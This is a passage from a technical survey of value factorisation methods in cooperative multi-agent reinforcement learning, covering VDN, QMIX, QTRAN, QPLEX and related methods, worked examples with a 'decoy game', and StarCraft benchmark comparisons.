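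*Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) describes VDN as crediting each agent based on how well its state and action predict the team's return. An agent that happens to be nearby whenever a teammate scores can therefore get some of the teammate's credit. VDN's sum of per-agent values suits tasks where the team reward is also a sum, with each part tied to one agent's own observations and actions.

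### The lazy agent

Sunehag and colleagues compared VDN with independent learners and with a centralised learner that chose among all joint actions. The centralised learner often produced a lazy agent, which sat idle while its partner did the work. Once one agent has a useful policy, the other's exploration mostly interferes with it and lowers the team reward, so the second agent learns not to try anything. They give the example of a two-player football team rewarded for each goal. The weaker player's shots go in less often, so that player learns to stop shooting.

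The tests used three two-agent grid games in which each agent saw only a small window of the map. In Switch, the agents must pass each other to reach goals at opposite ends, and the team scores a point for each arrival. In Fetch, they carry items back to a drop point, earning 3 points for a pick-up and 5 for a delivery. In Checkers, one agent gets 10 points for an apple and −10 for a lemon, while the other gets 1 and −1. The second agent should eat the lemons in the way and leave the apples to its partner, which slightly lowers its own score but raises the team's. Switch and Fetch each had three maps and Checkers had one, making seven tasks, and each design had ten runs of 50,000 episodes per task.

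Averaged over the tasks, every design that split the value did better than the independent learners and the plain centralised learner. But on the Fetch map with a single corridor, VDN with a separate network for each agent still produced a lazy agent. The version that learned to do this task perfectly used one network for both agents and told each agent its role. Sharing weights hurt performance in Checkers, where one agent's rewards are ten times the other's.

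Sunehag and colleagues also plotted the two learned values over a game of Fetch. Each agent's value rose shortly before its own pick-ups and deliveries, although the reward signal never identified which agent had earned it. This is good evidence that VDN can assign credit correctly when each reward closely follows one agent's visible action. When an agent acts as bait, however, the reward comes from its partners' attacks, often out of its sight, so the partners' values are better placed to predict it.

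### The individual-global-max condition

After training, each agent has to choose an action using only its own value function, and the separate choices should add up to the joint action that the team value rates highest. This requirement is the individual-global-max condition:

$$Q_{tot}\big(\boldsymbol{\tau},(u_1^*,\dots,u_n^*)\big) = \max_{\mathbf{u}} Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau},\mathbf{u})$$

where $u_i^*$ is the action that agent i's own value function rates highest.

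A sum satisfies the condition because each agent's choice affects only its own term. The condition also makes training computationally feasible. The training target needs the value of the best next joint action, and each agent can find its own part of that action separately. Six agents with 29 actions each then need only 174 values, instead of one for every joint action.

The condition concerns only which joint action has the highest learned team value. That value may still be inaccurate for the game, and Qᵢ need not measure what agent i contributed.

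### What the sum learns

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, worked out exactly which agent values a sum settles on. If every agent can tell the true state s, one round of fitting to a dataset D gives

$$Q_i(s,u_i) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[y(s,u_i,\mathbf{u}_{-i})\big] \;-\; \frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[y(s,\mathbf{u})\big] \;+\; w_i(s)$$

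The first term is the average target when agent i takes uᵢ and its teammates act as they do in the data. The second term subtracts most of the average target over all joint actions in the data. The terms wᵢ are arbitrary numbers that add up to zero across the agents, so they don't affect the team value or any agent's choice.

Wang and colleagues interpret this as counterfactual credit. The data serve as a default policy, and an action earns credit for doing better than that default. The factor (n − 1)/n makes the shares add up to the whole team value. If every joint action gave a reward of 6, two agents would each get 6 − 3 = 3, whereas COMA would give both of them 0.

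A larger difference is that COMA holds the teammates' actions fixed at what they actually did, while the sum averages over everything they do in the data. The sum therefore gives luring an enemy the same value whether the partner attacked the distracted enemy or also ran away.

With uniform data, where both agents choose at random, Fight and Lure again average 7 and 5 in the decoy game. Half the overall average of 6 comes off each, so each agent's value is 7 − 3 = 4 for Fight and 5 − 3 = 2 for Lure. These are the fitted team values:

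| Joint action | True payoff | Fitted team value |
|---|---|---|
| Both fight | 4 | 8 |
| One lures, one fights | 10 | 6 |
| Both lure | 0 | 4 |

The greedy choice is to fight together, which has a summed value of 8 but an actual reward of 4. More training on the same data does not help, because the updates to Lure cancel. The lucky lure traced earlier started from these same values and had an error of +4, but a double lure, with an error of −4, occurs just as often.

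The subtracted term does not depend on the agent's action, so VDN values Fight 2 points above Lure, the same gap as for an independent learner (7 against 5), and the two methods choose the same action. Whenever the closed form applies to a one-step game, VDN ranks each agent's actions exactly as independent Q-learning does. The methods differ in the size of the errors during training and, in longer games, in the targets.

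VDN can, however, keep a good sacrifice that the team has already found, as COMA can. Suppose agent 1 lures 90% of the time and agent 2 fights 90% of the time. The same formula gives agent 1 about 4.7 for Lure and 0.3 for Fight, and gives agent 2 about 5.1 for Fight and −3.3 for Lure. The team value when agent 1 lures and agent 2 fights is then about 9.8, so the greedy choice keeps the sacrifice. Having agent 2 lure and agent 1 fight also gives a reward of 10, but its fitted value is about −3. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that if each agent acts at random only rarely and the data come from the current policy, at least one stable set of values yields the optimal policy.

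The closed form requires data in which the agents choose independently and every joint action has some chance of appearing. Training in practice can break this condition, as well as the requirement that each agent can determine the state. Q-learning methods train on a replay buffer, a store of past episodes from many successive policies. If agent 1 lured early in training and agent 2 lured later, their actions are correlated in the buffer even though neither agent saw the other's choice. In SMAC, units also cannot see the whole map. Wang and colleagues left open whether weaker assumptions would be enough.

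They also found a two-state game in which fitting the team value as a sum of agent values to uniformly random data makes the values grow without limit when the discount factor exceeds 0.8. On nine SMAC maps, VDN learned poorly from stored episodes from another VDN run. But QTRAN and QPLEX, which can represent more kinds of team value, learned well from the same episodes.

### QMIX

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, observed that the individual-global-max condition does not require a sum. It is enough that raising any agent's value never lowers the team value:

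$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad\text{for every agent } i$$

If this holds, each agent can raise the team value as much as it can by picking its own top-rated action, whatever the others pick. This is monotonic mixing, and QMIX implements it in four parts.

1. **Agent networks.** Each agent has a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. It takes in the current observation and the agent's last action, and outputs a value for each available action.
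2. **The mixing network.** A small network takes the values of the chosen actions and outputs Q_tot. All its weights are zero or positive, which guarantees the inequality above.
3. **Weights from the state.** Separate networks, called hypernetworks, read the full state and produce the mixing weights, using absolute values to keep them from going negative. They also produce the biases (the constants that the mixing network adds), which may have either sign. The state does not enter the mixer directly as an input, because then a rise in any state feature, such as the enemy's health, could never lower the team value.
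4. **Training and acting.** The target is $y = r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{u}'} Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau}',\mathbf{u}',s')$, where an older copy of all the networks supplies the values on the right to keep the target steady. Gradient descent on the squared error updates the agent networks, the mixer's hypernetworks and the biases together. In play, the mixer and the hypernetworks drop out, and each agent takes its top-rated action.

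Rashid and colleagues built a two-step game to show the benefit of the extra flexibility. Agent 1 picks one of two payoff tables, and then both agents choose between actions A and B. One table always pays 7. The other pays 8 if both choose B, 1 if exactly one does, and 0 if neither does. Even with unlimited exploration, VDN estimated the best outcome in the second table at 6.51 (the closed-form solution gives 6.5), so agent 1 chose the table that pays 7. QMIX estimated it at 8.00, and its agents earned 8.

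The second table is monotonic because switching to B helps whatever the partner does. In the decoy game, switching to Lure helps if the partner fights but hurts if the partner lures, so no monotonic mixture can represent the game's values exactly.

### What a mixing weight measures

In QMIX, the error reaches each agent multiplied by the derivative of the team value with respect to that agent's value:

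$$\Delta Q_i = \alpha\,(y - Q_{tot})\,\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i}$$

Suppose that in some state the mixer computes 1.5 Q₁ + 0.5 Q₂, the two values are 2 and 4, and the target is 10. The prediction is 5, so the error is 5. With a learning rate of 0.1, agent 1's value rises by 0.75 and agent 2's by 0.25. Agent 1's value changes three times as much, so it is natural to say, as many papers do, that agent 1 got three times the credit. *NA²Q* (2023) defines credit assignment as inferring how the agents' value functions contribute to Q_tot, and calls the coefficients in the mixture "credits".

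But how much an agent's value contributes to the team value inside a network is different from how much its action contributes to the reward. If we halve all of agent 1's values and double its weight to 3, the team value of every joint action stays the same, and so does the team's behaviour, yet agent 1's "credit" doubles. In VDN the derivative is 1 for every agent, including one that stands in a corner throughout the battle. With a linear mixture like the one above, an agent's weight is also the same for every action it could have taken, so the weight cannot show which action helped.

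*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) lists properties that a causal measure of credit should have. Actions that cause nothing should get zero credit, and when baselines are equal, actions with larger effects should get proportionally more. The list concerns credit across time steps, but these two properties are not specific to time, and the mixing weight satisfies neither.

A better candidate is the difference between an agent's values for two of its actions, multiplied by the agent's weight, because rescaling doesn't change that product. In the decoy game with uniform data, the difference is −2 for luring instead of fighting. This is a causal effect because the agents acted at random and independently, as in a randomised trial. It is the average effect of luring alongside a partner who lures half the time, not the effect of this lure in this battle, where the partner fought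 and the team gained 6.

*Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws a related distinction. VDN and QMIX split up the network that approximates one global value, usually from a global reward. An older line of work starts from known local rewards and defines a separate value for each agent, which training can estimate directly. Only in the second case can an estimate of an agent's value be right or wrong, because that value is defined independently of the network.

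### The 2019 comparison

Samvelyan and colleagues compared four methods when they introduced SMAC. The scores are out of date, because later researchers got much better results from QMIX by tuning it, but many later papers use them as a baseline. Each figure is the median win rate over five training runs, taken at the best test point in the last 250,000 steps. The scripted rule sends all the units to attack the nearest enemy until it dies. The bottom row averages the 14 maps.

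| Map | QMIX | VDN | Independent Q-learning | COMA | Scripted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 0 |
| 2s3z | 99 | 97 | 75 | 43 | 90 |
| 1c3s5z | 97 | 91 | 21 | 31 | 81 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 97 | 97 | 34 | 7 | 12 |
| 3s5z | 97 | 84 | 10 | 1 | 42 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 87 | 91 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| bane_vs_bane | 85 | 94 | 99 | 64 | 43 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 70 | 70 | 49 | 1 | 0 |
| MMM2 | 69 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
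| 2c_vs_64zg | 58 | 21 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| corridor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 65.3 | 53.4 | 31.4 | 17.5 | 19.1 |

QMIX's lead over VDN comes mostly from three maps: 27m_vs_30m, 2c_vs_64zg and MMM2 (a mixed squad with a healing unit against a larger squad). Elsewhere the two are close, and VDN is ahead on two maps. On the two baiting maps, corridor and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, no method won more than 2% of battles, so any successful baiting that later papers report on these maps must come from changes made after this comparison.

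The table also shows that COMA, the only one of the four methods with an explicit counterfactual credit rule, scored below independent Q-learning on eight maps and above it on one. Samvelyan and colleagues attribute this to data use, since Q-learning methods can replay old episodes while COMA learns only from fresh ones. That is plausible, so score differences between these methods are poor evidence about whether explicit credit assignment helps.

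QMIX learned recognisable teamwork on easier maps. In the 2018 experiments, on a map with two Stalkers and three Zealots per side, its Zealots first blocked the enemy Zealots while the Stalkers shot from a safe distance. VDN's units ran to the left and attacked whatever came into range. Some of QMIX's units therefore fought to protect others, although the reward counted only damage, kills and wins.

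### Where QMIX's advantage comes from

The natural explanation for QMIX's lead is that its richer mixture assigns credit better. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by removing parts of QMIX, mainly on three maps.

Adding a state-dependent term to VDN's sum improved performance, but it still fell short of QMIX. Learned mixing weights that ignore the state did better than VDN with this term on two maps but very badly on the easy map 3s5z. A single linear mixing layer with state-dependent weights matched QMIX on 3s5z but did worse than QMIX on the other two maps. So far, these results seem to favor nonlinear mixing.

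The trained mixers were almost perfectly linear. On 2c_vs_64zg, a visible curve appeared only in the last few steps of the battle. Another variant had two linear layers with no nonlinearity between them. It can represent exactly the same functions as a single linear layer, yet it recovered most of QMIX's performance. In a regression test on random data, it also reduced its error faster than the single layer. Much of the advantage on these maps therefore came from the mixer being easier for gradient descent to adjust, and only a little from its ability to represent more complicated combinations of the agents' values.

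Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Identity-Aware Learning for Multi-Agent Value Decomposition*, asked whether QMIX's weights distinguish the agents. They defined an agent's credit as the derivative of the team value with respect to that agent's value. They then trained a version of QMIX in which the agents' values entered the mixer in a new random order at every training epoch, so the mixer could not learn a lasting weight for a particular agent. On the two SMAC maps they tried, this version performed about as well as the original and distributed credit similarly.

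Liu and colleagues call such credit ambiguous. The experiment doesn't rule out useful credit in the agent networks, which still learn which actions raise the team value. But it shows that a QMIX team can reach its usual win rate on those maps without weights that track which agent is which.

They also built a game, Turn, in which two agents must take turns eating apples while fences trap the agent that is waiting. Only one agent can contribute at any moment, so the correct credit assignment is known. QMIX's weights were sometimes larger for the trapped agent.

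Their remedy, CIA, adds a second training objective that rewards the mixer when a simple classifier can identify each agent from its pattern of weights over the episode. With CIA, the two agents' weights in Turn rose alternately, as they should. Adding CIA to QMIX and to QPLEX improved the results across six SMAC maps with five seeds each, most of all on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where almost all the baselines failed to learn anything effective.

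CIA's objective only requires credits to differ between agents, not to be correct, so a mixer could satisfy it by attaching an arbitrary signature to each agent. Liu and colleagues suggest that the objective may also help because distinct credits push agents that share one network towards different behaviour, which widens exploration. Turn is their only test in which the credits can be checked against the true ones.

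### Factorisation in 2026

QMIX has become a standard component. *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026) applies the same sums and mixers inside a single agent whose action has many parts, treating each part as a teammate. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) builds on VDN and QMIX for agents that send each other messages.

*SACHI* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) keeps QMIX's mixer unchanged and improves its inputs. Before an agent's network computes its values, attention layers blend in information from the other agents' observations. The table gives average rewards on four of the paper's five tasks, where higher is better. In Reference, each agent knows only its partner's destination. In Crypto, the goal is to send a message that an eavesdropper cannot read. In Adversary, it is to hide a target from an opponent, and in Disperse,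 to spread out over identical zones.

| Method | Reference | Crypto | Adversary | Disperse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | −36.1 | 42.4 | 33.5 | −2.36 |
| VDN | −38.4 | 47.7 | 18.7 | −2.59 |
| QMIX | −28.8 | −14.3 | 10.5 | −2.57 |
| SACHI | −25.4 | 48.0 | 85.0 | −0.37 |

On Adversary, independent learners beat both factored methods, and the same mixer went from 10.5 to 85.0 once the agents had better information. QTRAN and QPLEX reached 79.8 and 65.7 there but did worse than QMIX on Reference. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a more expressive factorisation is not enough unless the agents exchange information. Their result also suggests that a QMIX-based team's success is poor evidence about its mixer, since everything upstream of the mixer matters too.

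*Learning Who Talks to Whom* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also applies factorisation to teams of language models. It trains a small scheduler, ACTS, that decides in each round whether each of three language-model agents should broadcast, listen, work alone or drop out. The language models stay fixed. The reward is the final task score minus a penalty for the text the agents generate. ACTS uses a monotonic mixer whose weights depend on which agents are currently communicating with each other. Li and colleagues describe these weights as the team value's local sensitivity to each agent's utility, which is more accurate than calling them contributions.

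With the model GPT-OSS-120B, ACTS averaged 75.0% over nine benchmarks, against 71.8% for Agent Q-Mix, an earlier scheduler with a standard QMIX mixer, and 57.8% for a single direct prompt. It also used 15% fewer tokens than Agent Q-Mix. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash it averaged 69.4% against 63.2%. Some gaps are small. On AIME 2025, a maths contest with 30 problems, ACTS with GPT-OSS-120B led by 3.3 points, or one problem. ACTS also differs from Agent Q-Mix in how agents choose their partners, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new mixer, although Li and colleagues report that ablations support each component.

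None of this solves the problem in the decoy game, where the joint action with the highest learned value is not the best one. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses it by factorising in several rounds and requiring each round's greedy joint action to be strictly better than the previous round's.

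## Payoffs that defeat value factorisation

In VDN and QMIX, an agent has a single ranking of its actions for each history, whatever its teammates are about to do. In the decoy game, no single ranking is right for every combination of teammates' actions. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, call a value function non-monotonic when an agent's ranking of its own actions depends on what the others do.

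A monotonic mixer cannot represent a non-monotonic table exactly, so training produces an approximation. The approximation does no harm if it still ranks the best joint action highest.

### One good joint action among bad ones

The standard test is a one-step game for two agents with three actions each. They earn 12 if both take action A, lose 12 if only one does, and get nothing otherwise.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
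|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 12 | −12 | −12 |
| **B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the partner plays A. Playing A then averages 24p − 12, and playing B or C averages −12p, so A is better only if p is above 1/3. A partner who picks at random plays A exactly a third of the time, and all three actions average −4. If one agent then by chance plays A slightly less often, A looks worse to the other, who also plays it less, and soon both avoid it, a failure called relative overgeneralisation. *QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019) uses an earlier version of the game in which the payoff when both play A is 8 instead of 12, so A looks worse from the start, averaging −5.3 against a random partner while B and C average −4.

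*Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Harding and colleagues, 2021) gives the table that QMIX may learn for the 12-point game, with −12 throughout the first row and column and 0 everywhere else, so the agents settle for 0. In the 8-point version used by Son and colleagues, VDN and QMIX both chose joint actions worth 0, and QMIX valued the best joint action at −8.08. A lack of exploration was not the cause, because Son and colleagues trained with 20,000 steps of purely random actions.

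Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues attribute this failure mainly to QMIX's idealised objective, which weights every joint action equally. They argue that, under equal weights, a monotonic mixer that raised its estimate for the best joint action would lose more accuracy on the others than it gained. This argument does not hold for the 8-point game. The QMIX table they print for that game has a total squared error of 400. A table with 8 in the top corner and −6 in the other eight cells is also monotonic, has an error of 288, and picks the right action. The values that Son and colleagues measured correspond to an error of about 320. So QMIX could have represented a better answer in this game, but gradient descent did not find it.

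Their argument does hold in other games. *QPLEX* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) makes the 8-point game harder by paying 6 when both agents play B or both play C. The best monotonic table that picks A now has an error of 486, while one that picks B for both agents has an error of 344, so a perfectly trained QMIX would choose a payoff of 6 instead of 8.

### Three fits of the decoy game

The decoy game is small enough to find the best monotonic fit by hand. Two agents with two actions each can rank their actions in four ways. For each ranking, we start from the true payoffs, and wherever a lower-ranked joint action has a higher payoff than a higher-ranked one, we replace the conflicting payoffs with their average, weighted by how often each occurs in the data. We then keep the ranking with the smallest squared error.

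With uniform data, if both agents rank Fight above Lure, the factorised value of fighting together must be at least that of a lone lure. The true payoffs are 4 for fighting together and 10 for either lone lure, so the best fit under this ranking sets all three to 8 and keeps the double lure at 0. Its squared error is 16 + 4 + 4 = 24. The lowest possible error is about 51 if only one agent ranks Lure first and about 67 if both do, so the first fit is the best overall. Although three joint actions tie at 8, each agent strictly prefers Fight, because fighting gives 8 instead of 0 when the other agent lures. Both agents therefore fight, and the team gets 4 instead of the 10 it would get from a lone lure.

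Suppose agent 1 already lures 90% of the time and agent 2 fights 90% of the time. The good sacrifice, with agent 1 luring and agent 2 fighting, makes up 81% of the data. Fighting together and luring together make up 9% each, and the reversed roles 1%. If agent 1 ranks Lure first and agent 2 ranks Fight first, the fit is exact for the sacrifice (10) and for fighting together (4). This ranking can't value the double lure (0) below the reversed roles (10), so the fit gives both their weighted average, 1. The mean squared error is 0.9, against 2.9 for the ranking in which both prefer Fight, so the best fit keeps the sacrifice as the highest-valued joint action.

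If both agents fight 90% of the time, the reward has almost always been 10 when either one chose Lure, so the best fit ranks Lure first for both.

| Agent 1, agent 2 | True payoff | Fit to uniform data | Fit when 1 mostly lures, 2 mostly fights | Fit when both mostly fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight, Fight | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Lure, Fight | 10 | 8 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Fight, Lure | 10 | 8 | 1 | 9.5 |
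| Lure, Lure | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9.5 |
| **Joint action chosen** | | both fight | 1 lures, 2 fights | both lure |
| **Reward earned** | | 4 | 10 | 0 |

All three columns use the same mixer, payoffs and training objective. Whether the team learns the sacrifice depends on the data it collects as well as how the method splits credit. The outcome changes from the first column's to the second's when each agent sticks to its role about 73% of the time.

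*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses the term "stable point" for a joint action that agents choose again after training under the conditions that go with choosing it. With 10% exploration, one agent luring and one fighting is a stable point of the decoy game. Both fighting is not, because fitting the values to the resulting data switches both agents to Lure, and the data from both luring switch them back to Fight. Real training moves in small steps and replays old episodes, so a run need not swing back and forth. One agent may drift towards Lure before the other does, and the pair can then settle with one luring and one fighting.

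Agents therefore need random exploration to try the lure at all, but a lot of it pushes the data towards the uniform column. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues point out that QMIX in effect weights each joint action by how often it occurs in the replay buffer. When they lengthened the decay of ε from 50,000 steps to a million on two of the easier StarCraft maps, both versions of their own method did much better than QMIX. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues also report a result from *MAVEN*, a 2019 extension of QMIX, that more epsilon-greedy exploration makes QMIX's representational problem worse.

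### Adding a value without the constraint

The agents still need separate values to choose their actions, so several remedies keep these values and also train an unrestricted estimate of the joint action value.

Like VDN, QTRAN adds up the agents' values, but the sum does not have to match the payoff of every joint action. It must equal the unrestricted value for the joint action the agents currently prefer, and for every other joint action it may be too high but not too low. A correction term accounts for what the agents cannot see. On the 8-point game, the sum was 8.00 for the best joint action and 6.13 for one agent playing A alone, whose true payoff is −12. This 18-point error does not change which joint action the agents choose, because 6.13 is still below 8.00.

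In the decoy game, these conditions correctly rule out fighting together, but they do not produce a sacrifice. If agent 1 prefers Lure and agent 2 prefers Fight, the sum for that pair is 10, and the sum for the reversed roles must be at least 10. That is possible only if each agent values its two actions equally, so neither has a reason to choose one role over the other.

QTRAN also turns its conditions into penalties in the training objective, because enforcing them exactly would mean checking every joint action. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues blame this approximation for QTRAN's poor results on StarCraft. Amato cautions that the proofs show only that QTRAN satisfies the individual-global-max condition, not that it can represent every value function that satisfies it.

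Weighted QMIX keeps the monotonic mixer but changes how much each joint action's error counts. The idealised central version gives full weight to the best joint action and a smaller weight α to all the others. The optimistic version gives full weight to any joint action that the mixer currently undervalues, since it might be the best one. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues prove that for a small enough α, the largest value in the fitted table is at the best joint action.

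The proof concerns the joint table, but the agents choose actions from their own values. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point* gives a counterexample in which the agents miss the optimum for any α, and the decoy game behaves the same way. If one of the two sacrifices has a weight of 1 and everything else has a weight of 0.1, the best monotonic fit on uniform data is 9.5 for every outcome except mutual sacrifice, which gets 0. The weighted sacrifice shares the top value, as the theorem guarantees, but both agents still strictly prefer Fight.

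### Loosening the mixer

QPLEX changes the mixer instead. It splits each agent's value into the value of its best action, Vᵢ, and an advantage Aᵢ, which is 0 for the best action and negative for the rest. The team value is

$$Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau},\mathbf{u}) = \sum_i V_i(\boldsymbol{\tau}) + \sum_i \lambda_i(\boldsymbol{\tau},\mathbf{u})\,A_i(\boldsymbol{\tau},u_i), \qquad \lambda_i > 0$$

The second sum is 0 when every agent takes its own best action and negative for any other joint action, so the individual-global-max condition always holds. The weights λᵢ depend on the whole joint action, so the mixer can set the size of each shortfall separately.

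For the decoy game, let the best value be 10, let agent 1 prefer Lure and agent 2 prefer Fight, and give each agent's other action an advantage of −1. A weight of 6 on agent 1 makes fighting together worth 4, a weight of 10 on agent 2 makes the double lure worth 0, and tiny weights make the reversed roles worth just under 10. QPLEX can thus represent the true table as closely as we like, but it may not learn it. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point* shows that QPLEX has several suboptimal stable points, and training can leave the agents at one of them if they start out preferring it.

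*Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) dropped the constraint from QMIX altogether and collected data with an epsilon-greedy policy. In the 12-point game, the resulting mixer learned every payoff correctly and both agents chose A, while ordinary QMIX valued the best joint action at −12.

Their theoretical explanation is that under nearly greedy exploration, any perfect fit whose agents choose the wrong actions is unstable, so learning moves away from it. This cannot be right as stated. The loss they analyse is a weighted sum of squares, so it is never below zero, and gradient descent cannot reduce it further once the fit is perfect. The matrix-game results do not depend on this explanation, but it is unclear why the method works. The analysis also assumes a single best joint action, and the decoy game has two.

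### Crediting the best case

Liu, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Value Decomposition with Greedy Marginal Contribution Computation*, go back to explicit credit. Their method, AVGM, trains a critic Qᵢ that takes agent i's action together with the actions of the teammates it can see. It then finds the combination with the highest value, assumes that the teammates will play their part in it, and credits the agent with

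$$\phi_i^*(a) = Q_i(\tau_i,\mathbf{u}_{-i}^*,a) - Q_i(\tau_i,\mathbf{u}_{-i}^*,a^{lazy})$$

where **u**\*₋ᵢ is the teammates' part of the best combination and the lazy action is the one the agent would pick if it were alone. In the 12-point game, the partner's best part is A. If the lazy action is B, playing A earns a credit of 12 − (−12) = 24 and playing B earns 0. How often the partner has really played A no longer enters the calculation, so relative overgeneralisation cannot start.

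This is a difference reward with an optimistic guess in place of the teammates' actual actions. The optimism fails in the decoy game, where two combinations are worth 10. If both agents assume the partner will fight, both lure and the team gets 0. AVGM has a second difficulty with baiting because it credits cooperation only between agents that see each other. Once a bait runs out of sight of its teammates, AVGM trains it on a separate value for acting alone.

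The recurring problem is that the decoy game has two equally good solutions in which the agents take different actions. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) isolates this problem in a game with the same payoffs as the traffic junction: 1 if the two agents choose different actions and 0 otherwise. It proves that value decomposition cannot represent this game, and the learned team values can be arbitrary.

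*MAVEN* (2019) could help because its agents share a random variable, drawn by a learned policy, and each agent's values depend on it. For any fixed setting of the variable, the team value is monotonic in the agents' values, but different settings give different monotonic fits. One setting could stand for "agent 1 lures" and another for "agent 2 lures", which would settle who lures before anyone moves. However, the agents need to communicate at the first step, as Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues note.

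### Hunting with a fine for going alone

Researchers have mostly tested these remedies on predator-prey games. The agents chase prey on a grid, a capture by two or more agents together earns a reward, and an agent that tries alone costs the team a penalty. Raising the penalty makes the payoffs less monotonic. Liu, Xing and colleagues work out when this defeats a method with one fixed value per action. If a joint capture pays R, a lone attempt costs P, and each agent does something else with probability q, the agents learn to avoid capturing when

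$$\frac{R}{P} < \frac{2q-1}{1-q}$$

With q = 0.9, the reward must be at least eight times the penalty. Early in training q is high because most actions in these games are moves and only one or two are captures.

The table collects results from three papers. Son and colleagues used up to four predators and a capture reward of 1, and the other two used eight predators. QTRAN-alt is a variant of QTRAN with a stricter condition on the joint actions that the agents do not prefer, and MRVF is the multi-round method from *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point*.

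| Source | Agents | Penalty | Learned to capture | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 4 | 0.5 | VDN, QMIX, QTRAN | – |
| Son and colleagues | 4 | 1.5 | QTRAN-alt, slowly | VDN, QMIX, basic QTRAN |
| Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues | 8 | 2 | both weighted QMIX versions; QTRAN, more slowly | QMIX, QPLEX |
| *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point* | 8 | 0 | all methods | – |
| *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point* | 8 | 5 | MRVF | most others, with returns near 0 |

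In the second row, the VDN and QMIX predators learned to run away from the prey. QPLEX's failure in the third row is the clearest evidence that being able to represent a payoff is not enough. MRVF succeeds by fitting the payoffs in rounds. After each round, it subtracts the value of the joint action it just chose from every payoff and sets negative results to zero, so only better joint actions have positive values in the next round.

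Liu, Xing and colleagues ran a similar series of experiments with agents that lift cargo together. As the penalty for lifting alone rose from 0 to 0.3, only AVGM kept solving the task, while the other methods moved towards never lifting. Removing the greedy credit from AVGM made it perform much worse at a penalty of 0.3 but barely affected it at 0, which is good evidence that the credit rule was responsible for AVGM's success under the penalty.

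None of these tasks closely resembles baiting. In predator-prey, the agents do best by taking the same action at the same time, and the danger is that a partner fails to join in. In the decoy game, the danger is that the partner joins in. A method that makes every agent optimistic about bold actions solves the first problem but can cause the second.

### Is baiting a purely cooperative task?

Hu, Harding and colleagues argue for keeping the monotonicity constraint instead. They call a task semi-cooperative if every state has some group of agents whose values raise the team value when they rise and the others stay fixed. Two agents are competitive if a rise in one agent's value lowers the other's. A purely cooperative task is semi-cooperative and has no competitive agents. They show that a monotonic mixer can represent any purely cooperative task. If a rise in one agent's value lowered the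 team value, some other agent's value would have to fall, and the two would be competitive.

They say the constraint also speeds up learning in these tasks. Forcing each of N mixing weights to be positive halves its range, so the learner searches only (1/2)ᴺ of the original space, about a thousandth for ten weights. This argument is weak because the size of the space is a poor guide to how fast gradient descent moves through it. For example, the two-layer linear mixer described earlier learned better than the one-layer version, even though it had more weights and represented the same functions.

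Their experiments are more convincing. They removed the monotonicity constraint from the critics of two actor-critic methods, which do not need it to choose actions. Both methods then learned less efficiently on StarCraft maps, and one also did worse on a predator-prey game. With equal tuning, QMIX also beat the variants that relax its constraint.

They count SMAC as purely cooperative because its reward can be divided fairly: damage goes to the unit that dealt it, the reward for a kill to the units nearby, and the reward for winning to everyone. Baiting does not fit this division. In the decoy game, when agent 1 switches from Fight to Lure while its partner fights, its own damage falls from 2 to 0 and its partner's rises from 2 to 10. By their definition, the two agents are then competitive. They allow that QMIX can work if another division, such as an equal split, makes the task purely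 cooperative. But no division can make the decoy game's table monotonic, since the better action for each agent depends on the other's choice, so by their proposition the game is not purely cooperative.

A StarCraft battle lasts longer than the decoy game, and most of it may be monotonic even when the plan as a whole isn't. Once one Zealot has drawn the Zerglings away, its best move is to keep running almost whatever the others do, and the others' best move is to attack. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point* makes a related point about SMAC in general, that one agent's action in a single step has little effect on the result. The difficulty is at the start, when one unit has to run and the others have to stay. Even then, the units stand in different places, which gives the agents a way to tell themselves apart that the decoy game lacks.

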